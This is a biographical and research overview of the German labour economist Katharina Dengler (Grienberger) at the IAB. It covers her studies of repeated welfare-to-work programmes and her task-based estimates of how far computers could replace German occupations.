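# Katharina Dengler (now Katharina Grienberger): career and research at Germany's Institute for Employment Research

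## Education, doctorate and posts at the IAB

Katharina Dengler, who now publishes as Katharina Grienberger, is a German labour economist at the Institute for Employment Research (Institut für Arbeitsmarkt- und Berufsforschung, IAB) in Nuremberg, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Dengler's best-known work, written with the IAB researcher Britta Matthes, estimates the "substitution potential" of German occupations, which is the share of an occupation's core tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. Before that work, and for years alongside it, Dengler studied whether publicly funded programmes help welfare recipients find jobs.

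Dengler's name changed to Grienberger in 2022. In the publication list on her IAB staff page, *Dr Katharina Grienberger*, the earliest item under the new name is an article about digitalisation and gender inequality, published in the institute's magazine, IAB-Forum, on 13 June 2022. An English version followed on 22 November. A 2023 article describing a new dataset on occupations and a short piece of November 2023 for the website Teach Economy still carry the name Dengler, but the items from 2024 onwards carry the name Grienberger. Library users may need to search under both names. Her author record in the economics catalogue EconBiz, *Katharina Dengler*, covers publications from 2010 to 2022 and so leaves out the later updates of the automation estimates.

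### From Munich to Nuremberg

Dengler studied economics at the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and graduated in 2008 as a Diplom-Volkswirtin, the degree German universities gave economists before switching to bachelor's and master's degrees. Dengler joined the IAB as a researcher in January 2009, and the IAB lists no other employer. From 2010 to 2015 Dengler held a scholarship in the graduate programme that the IAB runs with the School of Business and Economics of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, and completed the doctorate in 2016.

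The graduate programme trains people for academic research and policy advice, and Dengler went on to do both. According to the IAB's *Profile*, a chapter of its 2016 annual report, the programme admitted up to six scholarship holders a year, for three years each. They received 1,150 euros a month, plus 1,800 euros a year for conferences and other thesis costs. An experienced IAB researcher acted as mentor. The teaching was in English, with compulsory modules on the sociological and economic basis of labour market research, statistics and econometrics, and good scientific practice. Many scholarship holders also worked up to ten hours a week in an IAB research unit or at a university chair.

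The IAB's *People* page lists "college members" of the programme as well as scholarship holders. College members receive no direct financial support and are either IAB staff or doctoral students of the Erlangen-Nuremberg school. Dengler held a scholarship, although the IAB dates the research post from a year earlier. The scholarship dates span more than the standard three years, but long doctorates did occur in the programme. The institute's table of thesis projects at the end of 2016 still included one that had started in January 2010.

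Neither the IAB's staff page nor the EconBiz record gives the title of Dengler's thesis, its supervisors or the university that awarded the degree. Erlangen-Nuremberg may have awarded it, since it jointly runs the programme, and its doctoral students there now earn a Dr. rer. pol., a doctorate in economics and social sciences, according to FAU's *GradAB at the Institute for Employment Research (IAB)*. But the scholarship doesn't confirm this, because professors from universities all over Germany examined the programme's theses. The subject is safer to guess, because Dengler wrote two IAB discussion papers alone between 2013 and 2016, both on what happens when welfare recipients go through several programmes in a row.

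### The institute and its data

The IAB celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 2017. In its annual report for that year, it described its task as building a bridge between research and practice. Under a legal mandate, it studies the labour market to advise policymakers. Its parent, the Federal Employment Agency, pays unemployment insurance benefits and places people in jobs. Together with local authorities, the agency also runs most of the jobcentres that look after welfare recipients.

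The main attraction of this arrangement for a researcher is the data. German employers must notify the social insurance system of every job subject to contributions, and the employment agencies and jobcentres record who is unemployed, who draws benefits and who enters which programme. The IAB links these records for each person. One of its datasets, the sample of integrated basic income biographies, combines the jobcentres' files with the employers' notifications, so researchers can follow someone's work before, during and after a spell on benefits. Collecting the same information by survey would require finding thousands of welfare recipients, persuading them to take part and relying on their memory of dates.

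The records have gaps that matter for both of Dengler's subjects. The employers' notifications do not cover civil servants or the self-employed, and the files do not show how keen a person was to work or what went on in the household. The IAB therefore also runs surveys, including a yearly panel on the labour market and social security, and links respondents' answers to the administrative records if they agree.

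The IAB is in a delicate position because it evaluates programmes run by its own parent, the Agency. In its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2016* (2017), it called its close ties to the Agency and to the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs a guarantee that findings reach decision-makers quickly. The Agency and the ministry can also reach the institute through these ties. Each autumn the institute puts its research programme before the Agency's governing bodies, and its coordinating staff hold talks with the ministry every half-year, as the IAB reported for 2016. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a result, but the better protection is that outsiders can check the work. Since 2004 a research data centre at the IAB has prepared the Agency's records for other researchers, who can analyse them as guests in Nuremberg and at sites in Germany, Britain and the United States,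 or send in their programs for controlled remote processing.

The institute has several publication series, and Dengler often published the same research in more than one of them.

The *IAB-Kurzbericht*, or short report, is for politicians, practitioners and journalists. It has appeared since July 1991, and the institute calls it its flagship. Dengler's short reports are 7 to 11 pages long. A research report (*IAB-Forschungsbericht*) is longer and presents current results from the institute's projects, with the method and detailed figures. In 2015, Dengler and Matthes published their first estimates of substitution potential as both a 7-page short report and a 32-page research report.

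The institute publishes its discussion papers online to spread findings quickly and let outside researchers criticise them before they go to print, according to the statement of purpose at the front of Dengler's *Effectiveness of Sequences of Classroom Training for Welfare Recipients* (2016). A later version of that 75-page paper appeared in a 2019 volume of the journal *Applied Economics*. A 2013 discussion paper on One-Euro-Jobs, temporary public-interest placements for people who keep their benefit and receive a small hourly allowance, was also followed by an article in that journal, in 2015. Where a discussion paper and an article both exist, the article is normally the one to cite, and the discussion paper gives the longer account.

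### Basic income support and the demand for evaluation

Dengler came to the IAB four years after Germany had rebuilt its welfare system. Until the end of 2004, two tax-funded schemes supported people without work. Unemployment assistance, which depended on former earnings, was for those whose insurance benefit had run out. Social assistance, which local authorities paid, was for people with no such claim. In January 2005 the last of the four "Hartz" laws, named after the Volkswagen manager who had chaired the reform commission, merged the two schemes for everyone able to work into basic income support, a means-tested benefit for them and their households. The benefit was governed by Book II of the Social Code (SGB II), and most Germans called it Hartz IV.

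The benefit also tops up low wages, so recipients can have jobs. Those without work must look for it and accept any reasonable job offer. In return, the jobcentre can place them in an active labour market programme, a publicly funded scheme to help unemployed people into work. Some programmes offer training, from a few weeks on job applications to longer vocational courses. In others, the state pays part of the wage to an employer or creates a temporary placement outside the regular labour market, such as a One-Euro-Job.

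The reform created work for evaluators partly because Section 55 of Book II requires regular research into the effects of basic income support. The IAB carries out this research, working closely with the labour ministry. Another clause let some local authorities run their jobcentres without the Agency as an experiment, and required the ministry to find out which model worked better. The ministry commissioned much of that comparison from institutes outside the IAB. Soon after arriving, Dengler took part in a commission of this kind as one of 19 contributors to a 314-page report on a wage subsidy for welfare recipients, which the ministry published in 2011.

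Unemployment fell steeply after 2005, and many observers credited the reforms. One study that the IAB summarised in 2016 followed people registered as unemployed in February 2005 until the end of 2009. About 30 per cent had moved into full-time or part-time work, but roughly a third were still unemployed or unemployed again. Direct moves into full-time jobs accounted for only 9 per cent of the reduction in unemployment, and moves into part-time jobs for another 4 per cent. Moves into the "second labour market", meaning publicly supported employment, accounted for 19 per cent. Such a placement takes a person out of the unemployment count on the day it starts, but the count doesn't record whether it leads to a regular job.

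The number of participants who later find work is also not enough to judge a programme, because welfare recipients differ greatly in their chances. The IAB's panel survey for 2012 to 2014 looked at obstacles to employment such as poor health or missing qualifications. Only 5 per cent of recipients aged 15 to 64 had none, 17 per cent had one, and 78 per cent had several. Among those with no obstacle, 32 per cent found a job within a year that paid enough to leave the benefit, compared with 18 per cent of those with one obstacle, 8 per cent with two and 4 per cent with three. A programme that does nothing for its participants can therefore have a better record than a useful one if its participants have fewer obstacles.

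Evaluators deal with this by comparing each participant with non-participants who resembled them at the start. The administrative records make this possible because they cover many non-participants and contain a lot of information about each person's past. But evaluators can match people only on what the records show. If jobcentre staff send the more motivated of two otherwise similar people on a course, evaluators will wrongly attribute the effect of that motivation to the course.

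A careful comparison can show effects that a simple success rate would hide. A 2016 IAB discussion paper examined whether mini-jobs, which have low earnings, help unemployed recipients into regular employment, using data on single people without children who had entered the benefit in 2005 and 2006. Men who took a mini-job between four and nine months after entry were about 13 percentage points more likely to hold a regular job three years after entry than similar men who had not yet taken one. Mini-jobs taken right at the start made almost no difference. Dengler's own evaluations deal with a related problem, the order and repetition of programmes.

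### Two lines of research that overlapped

Dengler's publications do not divide into a welfare period before her doctorate and an automation period after it. The table lists a selection of them.

| Year | Welfare recipients and programmes | Occupations, tasks and automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Research report on programme sequences | – |
| 2013 | Discussion paper on One-Euro-Jobs; joint article on intensified job placement support | – |
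| 2014 | – | Method report on measuring the tasks of occupations |
| 2015 | Journal article on One-Euro-Jobs | First estimates of substitution potential |
| 2016 | Discussion paper on classroom training | Estimates for the federal states |
| 2018 | – | Updated estimates; article in an international journal |
| 2019 | Journal articles on classroom training and on job quality | Evidence to a commission of the German parliament |
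| 2021 | Joint article on moves from welfare into stable jobs | Second update; joint article on fear of losing one's job |
| 2022 | Joint article on recipients' unemployment during the pandemic | Joint articles on gender inequality and on employees' health |
| 2024 | – | Third update |

Slow journal publication explains some of the overlap, since the 2019 article on classroom training is the reviewed version of the 2016 discussion paper. But the 2021 and 2022 articles on welfare recipients, written with the IAB researcher Katrin Hohmeyer and others, were new work, and the second dealt with a pandemic that began after the automation research did. The overlap also shows in *Effectiveness of Active Labour Market Programmes on the Job Quality*, which examines how four major programmes affected welfare recipients and lists Dengler's affiliation as the IAB's research group on occupational labour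 markets.

Dengler was soon publishing more on automation than on any other subject. EconBiz lists 39 titles for Dengler, 24 of them from 2016 and 2017. Many of these come from a single project, in which Dengler and the IAB's regional offices calculated the substitution potential for one federal state after another and published 14 separate regional reports. The number of publications therefore exaggerates how far Dengler's research interest had shifted by then.

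Both subjects also suited the IAB's priorities. Its four focus topics in 2016 included work in the digitalised world as well as long-term unemployment and benefit receipt. Dengler's most recent welfare study is the 2022 article on the pandemic. The two projects that the IAB lists as ongoing are both about occupations, although she still belongs to its working group on social protection.

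## Do repeated programmes help welfare recipients into work?

The first study on Dengler's publication list, *Maßnahmesequenzen im SGB II* ("Programme sequences under Book II"; Dengler and Hohmeyer 2010), examines how often welfare recipients go through more than one active labour market programme. About 40 per cent of people who took part in one programme went on to another, according to Dengler's later summary of the study. The most common sequences consisted of classroom training and One-Euro-Jobs. People with little education and a long time on the benefit often got several One-Euro-Jobs, while those with better prospects got other programmes, such as subsidised employment.

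Dengler and Hohmeyer also noticed that recipients with good prospects tend to leave the benefit early, so the people left to join a second or third programme are those who would have found it hardest to get a job anyway. Simply counting who finds work will therefore make repeated programmes look bad even if they help.

Repeated programmes could help people into work if each one builds on the last. A One-Euro-Job might get someone used to working hours again, a course might then teach them a skill, and a wage subsidy might persuade an employer to hire them. But repeated programmes could also make finding work harder, because participants may have less time to look for a job, which economists call a lock-in effect, and employers may see several placements as a bad sign. Dengler uses the term "programme career" for spending years in programmes without getting closer to a regular job.

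Many sequences were probably unplanned. In *Effectiveness of sequences of One-Euro-Jobs* (2013), Dengler lists reasons why jobcentres might assign people badly. Staff had heavy caseloads and, just after the 2005 reform, little experience. Governments wanted lower unemployment figures. Until 2012, the law also required jobcentres to place people under 25 without delay, with a One-Euro-Job as the last resort.

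### Why a second programme is hard to evaluate

Matching participants with similar non-participants can work for evaluating a single programme. A sequence is harder to evaluate because the jobcentre decides about the second programme after the first has already changed people's circumstances. Suppose two women do the same One-Euro-Job, and one of them also picks up a mini-job. Her caseworker may now see less need for another placement. If an evaluator ignores the mini-job, the comparison will be between women with different job prospects. Matching on the mini-job creates another problem, because it may be a result of the One-Euro-Job, in which case matching would remove part of the effect being measured.

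Dengler matched people in stages, using a method that the econometrician Michael Lechner had developed for this problem. She took everyone who had a One-Euro-Job soon after starting to receive the benefit, and estimated how this group would have fared with two One-Euro-Jobs in a row and with none.

For the estimate with none, she paired each person in the group with someone who had not taken a One-Euro-Job at the start but whose records at entry made them about equally likely to do so. She then looked for a person who had gone without one in both periods and who resembled that match at entry and in what had happened since. For the estimate with two, she paired each person in the group with someone who had gone on to another One-Euro-Job and had a similar record up to that point. The effect is the difference between two weighted averages:

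effect = (Σ w·y ÷ Σ w, people with two One-Euro-Jobs) − (Σ w·y ÷ Σ w, people with none)

Here y is 1 if a person has a regular job in a given month and 0 if not, and w is the number of times that person was used as a match. The result applies to people who took a first One-Euro-Job. The method can't estimate the effect of two One-Euro-Jobs compared with none for people who actually took two, because what happened during the first partly determined who took a second.

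All this assumes that the records contain everything that influences both assignment to a programme and the chance of a job later, at each of the two stages. Dengler had data on age, education, partner, children, past jobs and wages, earlier programmes and the local unemployment rate, plus each person's mini-jobs, benefit income and children by the start of the second period, but not on motivation. In the 2016 paper on classroom training, Dengler argues that long work histories capture motivation indirectly. This is plausible for the first assignment but less convincing for the second, because by then a caseworker has seen for six months whether someone turned up on time. Data on benefit sanctions might have filled part of this gap, but they were incomplete before 2007.

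The method also assumes that one person's result does not depend on how many others take part. Dengler notes that this is likely to hold if a programme is not large. One-Euro-Jobs took in about 600,000 to 700,000 people a year between 2005 and 2009.

### Two One-Euro-Jobs, one or none

A One-Euro-Job usually lasted about half a year, averaged no more than 30 hours a week, and paid one to two euros an hour. It had to involve work that nobody would do without the subsidy. This rule protects regular jobs, but participants may learn few skills that employers want as a result.

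Dengler started with everyone who began receiving the benefit between October 2005 and September 2006, about two million people. She excluded, among others, those who already had a job or had drawn the benefit in the previous three months, which left 1,019,067 people. The first One-Euro-Job had to start within 122 days of entry and have a planned length of no more than 183 days. The next had to start within 122 days of the end of that half-year. Lechner had divided time into fixed intervals, which could make one long programme look like two short ones. Dengler's windows avoid this problem. People without a placement had no start date from which to count time, so she drew one at random for each of them.

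Only 1,759 people had two One-Euro-Jobs in a row by this definition, 367 of them women in West Germany. The most striking result was for these women. Twelve months after the start of the second period, 18.7 per cent of the matched West German women with two One-Euro-Jobs had a regular, unsubsidised job, compared with 10.6 per cent of those with none, a gap of 8.1 percentage points. A month later the estimated gap was about 12 points, a big jump that is probably partly due to the small numbers. Almost the same share of both groups still received the benefit (75.0 and 75.4 per cent), perhaps because the jobs were part-time or badly paid.

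Dengler suggests that One-Euro-Jobs suited women better than men because women more often worked in child care and care for the elderly, where employers needed staff, and some were returning to work after years at home with children. But the matching worked badly for West German women. Before matching, those with two One-Euro-Jobs were 31 percentage points less likely to have children than those with no One-Euro-Job, and after matching they were still 25 points less likely. Women without children can usually take a job more easily, which may explain some of the difference in employment. The women with two One-Euro-Jobs had also been in more programmes before, which suggests poorer job prospects, so Dengler concludes that the bias could go either way.

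Another problem is that comparing two placements with none can't show whether the second one was worth doing. Dengler did not compare two One-Euro-Jobs with a single early one, but figures in the 2013 paper allow a rough check, because she matched all four histories to people who had started with a One-Euro-Job.

| In regular work 12 months after the start of the second period (%) | Two One-Euro-Jobs | Early one only | Later one only | None |
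|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German women | 18.7 | 17.3 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| West German men | 18.0 | 19.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| East German women | 13.9 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| East German men | 17.7 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 14.4 |

A second One-Euro-Job adds 1.4 points for West German women and nothing for the other three groups. The matching differed slightly between the columns, and nobody has tested these figures for significance, so they are only a rough guide. Still, most of the apparent benefit of two placements seems to come from the first.

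Dengler compared an early One-Euro-Job with a later one. Starting early looked better for East German men, at 18.0 against 11.0 per cent, and to a lesser extent for East German women. Timing explains part of this difference, because outcomes are measured from the second period, when the early group has finished its placement and the late group is just beginning. For West German men, Dengler repeated the analysis with a stricter rule that allowed no other programme to start during either half-year. Two One-Euro-Jobs again made no clear difference compared with none, but a small advantage of starting early disappeared.

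Dengler found no clear lock-in effect during the second placement. Earlier studies of single One-Euro-Jobs had mostly found one, with participants 2 to 4 percentage points less likely to have a regular job in the first months. She suggests that working 30 hours a week left people time to search, and that the small allowance gave them a reason to leave. But the analysis covers only people who were still on the benefit without a regular job when the second period began, so it misses any effect of the first placement on how quickly people found work.

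The evidence for programme careers is stronger. Twelve months after the second One-Euro-Job began, 17.4 per cent of East German men who had taken two were in a One-Euro-Job, compared with 2.6 per cent of similar men who had taken none. The journal version, *Effectiveness of sequences of One-Euro-Jobs for welfare recipients in Germany* (Dengler 2015), has the same overall pattern, including the gains for women and the signs of programme careers.

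### Classroom training

Dengler then applied the same method to classroom training in West Germany. These courses lasted up to two weeks for job applications, four weeks for an aptitude test or eight weeks for skills such as computing or languages. This time she also compared taking two programmes with taking one, which had been missing before.

| Comparison | Effect on regular work | Effect on leaving the benefit |
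|---|---|---|
| Two courses or none | Women: up to about 13 points higher; men: about 7 points, mostly not significant | Mostly none |
| One course at once or one later | 1 to 3 points higher in the first three months, then none | 2 to 5 points higher, mainly in the first year |
| Two courses or only the later one | Almost none | Almost none |
| Course and One-Euro-Job, or only the One-Euro-Job | Mostly none | Men: 6 to 8 points higher at times |

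West German women again gained most from two programmes compared with none, but they were again the group with the worst match. After matching, the average standardised difference between women who took two programmes and women who took none was 11.4 per cent, whereas the usual standard for a simple match is 3 to 5 per cent. Dengler thought the estimated effect on women's employment was probably too high. Two courses were hardly ever better than one, and Dengler concluded that jobcentres should avoid multiple programmes in some cases.

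People who started a course right away left the benefit sooner, but after three months they were no more likely to have a regular job. Dengler thinks this is because a compulsory course tests whether people are willing to work, and some leave the benefit when they face one. In support, she cites a Danish experiment in which none of the programmes helped people out of unemployment faster, but the prospect of having to join one did. In Germany, just announcing a One-Euro-Job makes recipients search harder for work, but it doesn't raise their chances of having a job in the short term.

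Evidence from other countries suggests that the order of programmes matters more than the number. In Denmark, Brian Krogh Graversen found that welfare recipients moved into work faster after a first programme, but that a second had mostly negative effects. In Austria, Lechner and Stephan Wiehler found that help with job search was more effective after a training course than before it.

### Planned sequences and better jobs

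One German scheme, the JobPerspective, did prescribe an order. From 2007 it paid a permanent wage subsidy to employers who hired long-term unemployed people with at least two further serious obstacles to work. Jobcentres first had to try at least six months of intensified support with existing programmes. Dengler, Hohmeyer, Andreas Moczall and Joachim Wolff examined this phase in 2013 by comparing changes over time for the target group and for other recipients. They found only modestly more support for the target group, who spent about 0.2 to 0.6 days more in other subsidised jobs, according to Dengler's summary. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a planned sequence works, because jobcentres had barely carried one out. The 2011 report for the labour ministry, to which Dengler also contributed, evaluated the subsidy itself, under Section 16e of Book II.

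Dengler next looked at the quality of the jobs people found. Since recipients can't turn down a reasonable offer, a programme could raise employment by pushing them into bad jobs. In *Effectiveness of active labour market programmes on the job quality of welfare recipients* (2019), Dengler used ordinary propensity score matching to study four major programmes one at a time. According to the IAB, the measures included how long the job lasted, its type and the tasks it involved. Participants were more likely to find a job and, on some measures, more likely to hold a good one. Further vocational training, which is longer than classroom training and can lead to a qualification, worked especially well for West German women.

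This is reassuring, but it doesn't mean that programmes improved the average job. When more people find work, the number in good jobs normally rises too, even if the share of jobs that are good stays the same.

In her later work on welfare recipients, Dengler moved away from studying particular programmes. A 2021 article with Hohmeyer and Cordula Zabel is about which recipients move into jobs and whether those jobs last. Her 2022 article follows recipients' unemployment through the pandemic.

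### Later evaluations

Dengler's studies support using one suitable programme more strongly than repeating programmes, but they leave open whether a well-planned sequence would do better. Much depends on whether jobcentres match people to the right programme. Goller, Harrer, Lechner and colleagues (2021) tested this for three job-search and training programmes, using machine learning to estimate how the effects differed between long-term unemployed people. All three programmes helped participants into work, and placement services helped most. But jobcentres assigned people to programmes no more effectively than random allocation would have.

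There may be no suitable programme for some recipients, because no employer will hire them. In the 2013 paper, Dengler suggested a "social labour market" of publicly supported jobs as an alternative to programme careers. The federal government later ran such a pilot project, which explicitly aimed to improve social integration rather than the chances of re-employment. By that standard, One-Euro-Jobs may also have done some good. In 2017, Andreas Knabe and colleagues found that participation was associated with higher life satisfaction, but their data came from a single point in time and can't show that the placements caused it.

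## Measuring automation by tasks: the work with Britta Matthes

Dengler came to automation through a question about wages. In 2003 the American economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers take over tasks that follow fixed rules, such as bookkeeping, but only assist with tasks such as management. People with mid-level qualifications do much of the rule-bound work, so this task-based approach could explain why their pay had fallen behind pay at the top and the bottom. In Germany, employment had shifted towards the top and bottom since the 1990s, but researchers had been unable to trace a similar shift in wages to changing tasks. Dengler, Matthes and Paulus (2014), in *Berufliche Tasks auf dem deutschen Arbeitsmarkt* ("Occupational tasks in the German labour market"), left open whether wages had not shifted in this way or earlier researchers had measured tasks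 badly. They offered a new measure, developed in a project that ran from April 2012 to December 2014, according to IAB's *Tasks on the German Labor Market*.

Britta Matthes headed the IAB's research group on occupational labour markets, where Dengler worked. Matthes had already tried to measure tasks by telephone survey. She and her colleagues found that people are poor judges of whether a computer could replace their work, so they asked how complex the work was and how much freedom it allowed. She also advised on a survey of job tasks by Germany's vocational training institute, and Alda, Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann thank her in *BIBB Supplemental Task Survey to the Employment Survey 2012* (2013). Dengler and Matthes's co-author, Wiebke Paulus, worked in the Federal Employment Agency's statistics department.

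The three describe their work as joint and do not say who did which part. Their names are listed alphabetically, both before and after Dengler became Grienberger, so the order does not show who contributed what. Dengler did present the results alone several times.

### Sorting the tasks in BERUFENET

The new measure used BERUFENET, the Agency's expert database of occupations, which careers advisers and job placement staff consult. In 2014 it covered about 3,900 occupations and 8,000 tasks and areas of knowledge. It grew out of a 1980s catalogue for matching vacancies with jobseekers by computer. Editors update it using job advertisements, employers' requests and training courses, and in 2014 they checked about ten new entries a month.

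BERUFENET separates core tasks, which are essential to an occupation, from further tasks, which may be useful. Knitting is a core task for a knitter but only a further task for someone who operates knitting machines. Dengler and her colleagues counted only core tasks.

Three coders independently assigned each task on the list to one of five types, which the economist Alexandra Spitz-Oener had introduced for Germany. They did not look up which occupations each task belonged to.

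| Task type | Example from the coding | Could a computer replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical non-routine | Planning the use of equipment | No |
| Interactive non-routine | Telephone directory enquiries | No |
| Cognitive routine | Maintaining product data | Yes |
| Manual routine | Hot vulcanising of rubber | Yes |
| Manual non-routine | Bricklaying | No |

A task is "routine" here if a programmer could break it down into steps for a machine, however much skill a person needs to do it. The word does not mean habitual. When the coders were unsure, they looked up whether computers could already do the task. A task can therefore change from non-routine to routine, as driving an underground train did once driverless trains worked.

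The coders discussed their disagreements and turned the outcomes into rules. Many rules depend on a word in the task's name. For example, the coders normally classed a task as analytical if its name included "management", and as cognitive routine if it included "administration", "testing" or "diagnostics". They allowed exceptions, such as post management, which they considered replaceable. Rules like these make the coding consistent, but a bad rule can affect many occupations.

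Most of the results looked sensible. University teachers had only analytical and interactive tasks, while 51 per cent of office workers' tasks were cognitive routine. Interpreters and translators ranked among the occupations with the highest share of interactive non-routine tasks, but machine translation has since made that ranking harder to defend.

### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

While this project was under way, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published a paper in 2013 that changed the public debate. They had machine learning researchers judge whether 70 US occupations could be automated as a whole. They used a statistical model to extend these judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They estimated that about 47 per cent of US employees worked in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent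 of being automated, perhaps within ten to twenty years.

Frey and Osborne had good reasons to look ahead, since a list of what machines can already do goes out of date quickly. Autor and his colleagues had used driving a lorry as an example of work that computers could not take over, and ten years later self-driving vehicles were on test roads. Frey and Osborne also made clear that they were estimating what would be technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear.

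Other researchers then applied the American probabilities to German occupations. Carsten Brzeski and Inga Burk estimated that 59 per cent of German employees were at risk, while Holger Bonin, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 42 per cent using a slightly different method.

In December 2015, Dengler and Matthes argued against both the method and its transfer to Germany in *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar* ("Humans are fully replaceable in hardly any occupation"). They wrote that computers take over single tasks and rarely a whole occupation. They also thought that technology experts usually overestimate the effects of new technology, and that it therefore made sense to establish what was already possible before speculating about the future.

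They argued against the transfer because the two labour markets differ. The United States has more graduates and managers, while Germany has more office workers and craftspeople. German apprenticeships, and the master craftsman and technician courses that build on them, create many distinct skilled occupations, whereas most American high school leavers work in jobs that need little more than a short induction. Even within Europe, researchers had struggled to show that occupations with the same name involve the same work.

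### How the calculation works

Dengler and Matthes used the 2014 coding directly for their first estimates. They counted a core task as replaceable if it belonged to one of the two routine types, so Dengler (2016), in *The impacts of digitalisation on the working environment*, defines the substitution potential as the share of routine tasks. In the 2014 report, 44 per cent of tailors' tasks were manual routine and 18 per cent were cognitive routine, which would give tailors a potential of about 62 per cent.

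For a single occupation, the formula is:

substitution potential = replaceable core tasks ÷ all core tasks

For a larger group, such as all manufacturing occupations, the potential is an average in which each occupation counts in proportion to its number of employees:

group potential = Σ (employees in the occupation ÷ employees in the group) × potential of the occupation

Germany has employment figures for about 1,200 small groups of occupations, but not for each of the thousands of individual occupations in BERUFENET, so every occupation within a group counts equally.

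Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026), in *Strukturwandel in Thüringen* ("Structural change in Thuringia"), work through an example from the 2022 estimates. A stenotypist has two core tasks, general office work and fast shorthand. The coders judged both replaceable, so the potential is 100 per cent. A phonotypist, who types from recordings, has four core tasks. Office work and typing from recordings are replaceable, but typing at up to 240 keystrokes and typing at over 240 are not, so the potential is 50 per cent. The two occupations form one small group with a potential of 75 per cent, their unweighted average. This group and 32 others make up a larger segment, whose potential is the average of theirs, weighted by employment. The segment's potential is 69.4 per cent in Germany and 67.9 per cent in Thuringia, where a slightly smaller share of the segment's workers are in its more replaceable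 occupations.

The example also shows how much these estimates depend on the way BERUFENET divides up the work. If it listed typing once instead of twice, the phonotypist's potential would rise to 67 per cent and the group's to 83 per cent. If most of the group's 42,172 employees are phonotypists, the group's estimate of 75 per cent is too high even with the existing list.

Each task counts equally, however long it takes. A cook has 14 core tasks in the 2014 report, and costing counts as much as preparing and arranging dishes. But soups, sauces, roasts and side dishes each have their own entry, so cooking still dominates the total. BERUFENET's editors compiled the task lists to help staff fill vacancies, and Dengler and her colleagues acknowledge that the entries follow no uniform scheme.

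The coding also counts a task as replaceable only if a machine can do all of it automatically, so a tool that halves the time a person needs makes no difference. Bus drivers therefore had a potential of zero in 2013 despite driver assistance systems. This rule understates how much technology can change an occupation. Other errors could overstate or understate the potential. BERUFENET treats "packing" as one task, for example, but Kropp and colleagues point out that it can mean different things in a sweet factory and a port. They accept that individual judgements are open to criticism but argue that the results are sound overall.

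### From 47 to 15 per cent

With the technology of 2013, about 15 per cent of employees, or 4.4 million people, worked in occupations with a high substitution potential (above 70 per cent). This and the following figures cover only jobs subject to social insurance contributions. Another 45 per cent worked in occupations with a potential between 30 and 70 per cent, and 40 per cent in those at or below 30 per cent. Manufacturing occupations averaged more than 70 per cent, and social and cultural services had the lowest potential. Computers could do every core task in only 20 of about 1,200 occupations, including proofreading, and no core tasks in 170, including teaching and hairdressing.

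The figures for skill levels were less expected. Occupations that normally require an apprenticeship had almost the same potential (45.4 per cent) as helper jobs that require no training (46.0 per cent). Dengler and Matthes explain that helpers often do manual work that is hard to program. The potential was clearly lower only in jobs that require further qualifications, at 33.4 per cent for specialists such as master craftspeople and 18.8 per cent for experts, who usually need at least four years of higher education.

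The 15 per cent figure depends heavily on setting the threshold for high potential at 70 per cent. The short report shows how many employees fall into each band of potential, so the share can be recalculated for other thresholds. The share of employees in high-potential occupations would have been about 40 per cent with a threshold of 50 per cent, about 24 per cent with a threshold of 60 per cent, and 6 per cent with a threshold of 80 per cent.

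Dengler and Matthes's best evidence against Frey and Osborne came in a later journal article, *The impacts of digital transformation on the labour market* (2018), which used the same data to calculate the share of employees in Germany working in replaceable occupations in two ways. The share was about 47 per cent when they assumed that computers replace entire occupations, and 15 per cent when they assumed that computers replace only certain tasks.

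This supports their argument about tasks much better than their argument about Germany. German data gave the same 47 per cent as American data when whole occupations were counted, so most of the difference seems to come from counting tasks instead. The match with Frey and Osborne's figure is partly luck, though, because theirs was for the next ten to twenty years and the German one was for 2013.

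Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn took a third approach. They used an international survey in which workers report what they do in their own jobs, so two people in the same occupation can face different risks. Kropp and Dengler (2019) report in *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Regional Labour Markets in Germany* that such studies put only 9 per cent of US employees and 12 per cent of German employees at risk. Gregory and Zierahn had also helped produce the 42 per cent estimate for Germany, so taking individual tasks into account lowered their own estimate by about 30 percentage points. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn later concluded in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* ("Digitalisation and the future of work") that estimates of what technology could automate are often much too high.

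Kropp and Dengler object that these studies still rely on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The objection is fair, because the survey records what people do but not whether a machine could do it. This reliance also makes the 12 per cent a forecast, unlike the 15 per cent, so the similarity of the two figures proves little.

Surveys have a clear advantage over BERUFENET because they capture differences between workers in the same occupation. BERUFENET describes each occupation once, as if everyone in it did the same work. Kropp and Dengler concede that ignoring these differences may overstate the share of jobs that machines could take over. In *On the measurement of tasks*, the economist Eduard Storm compared German survey and expert data and estimated that expert data distort the link between tasks and wages by 26 to 34 per cent. The reason was that expert data leave out differences between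 individuals, not that experts and workers disagree about the tasks. His percentages can't be applied to substitution potentials, but BERUFENET leaves out the same kind of differences. Surveys, however, reach few people in rare occupations. In 2014 Dengler and her colleagues recommended using the two kinds of data together.

### Four rounds of estimates

The IAB repeats the calculation every three years. By the 2022 round, the coders were judging more than 9,000 tasks in about 4,600 occupations.

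| State of technology | Employees in occupations with a high substitution potential | Segment with the largest rise in potential |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 15% | – |
| 2016 | 25% | Transport and logistics |
| 2019 | 34% | Security |
| 2022 | 38% | IT and natural science services |

The jump between 2013 and 2016 came from technologies that had become ready for the market, especially machine learning and robots that work alongside people, along with early uses of 3D printing and virtual reality. For example, software could check insurance applications fully automatically, and 3D printers could make dentures. In *Substitution potential of occupations*, Dengler and Matthes (2018) concluded that occupations were changing more slowly than the technology.

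In IT and science occupations, however, the potential fell slightly, as it did in health occupations. According to IAB's *Substitution potentials of Occupations and Changeability of Occupational Profiles* (2019), a summary of a talk by Dengler, the work in these occupations had changed enough to keep up with technology. Under the formula, new core tasks that machines can't do lower an occupation's potential even if all the old ones remain replaceable.

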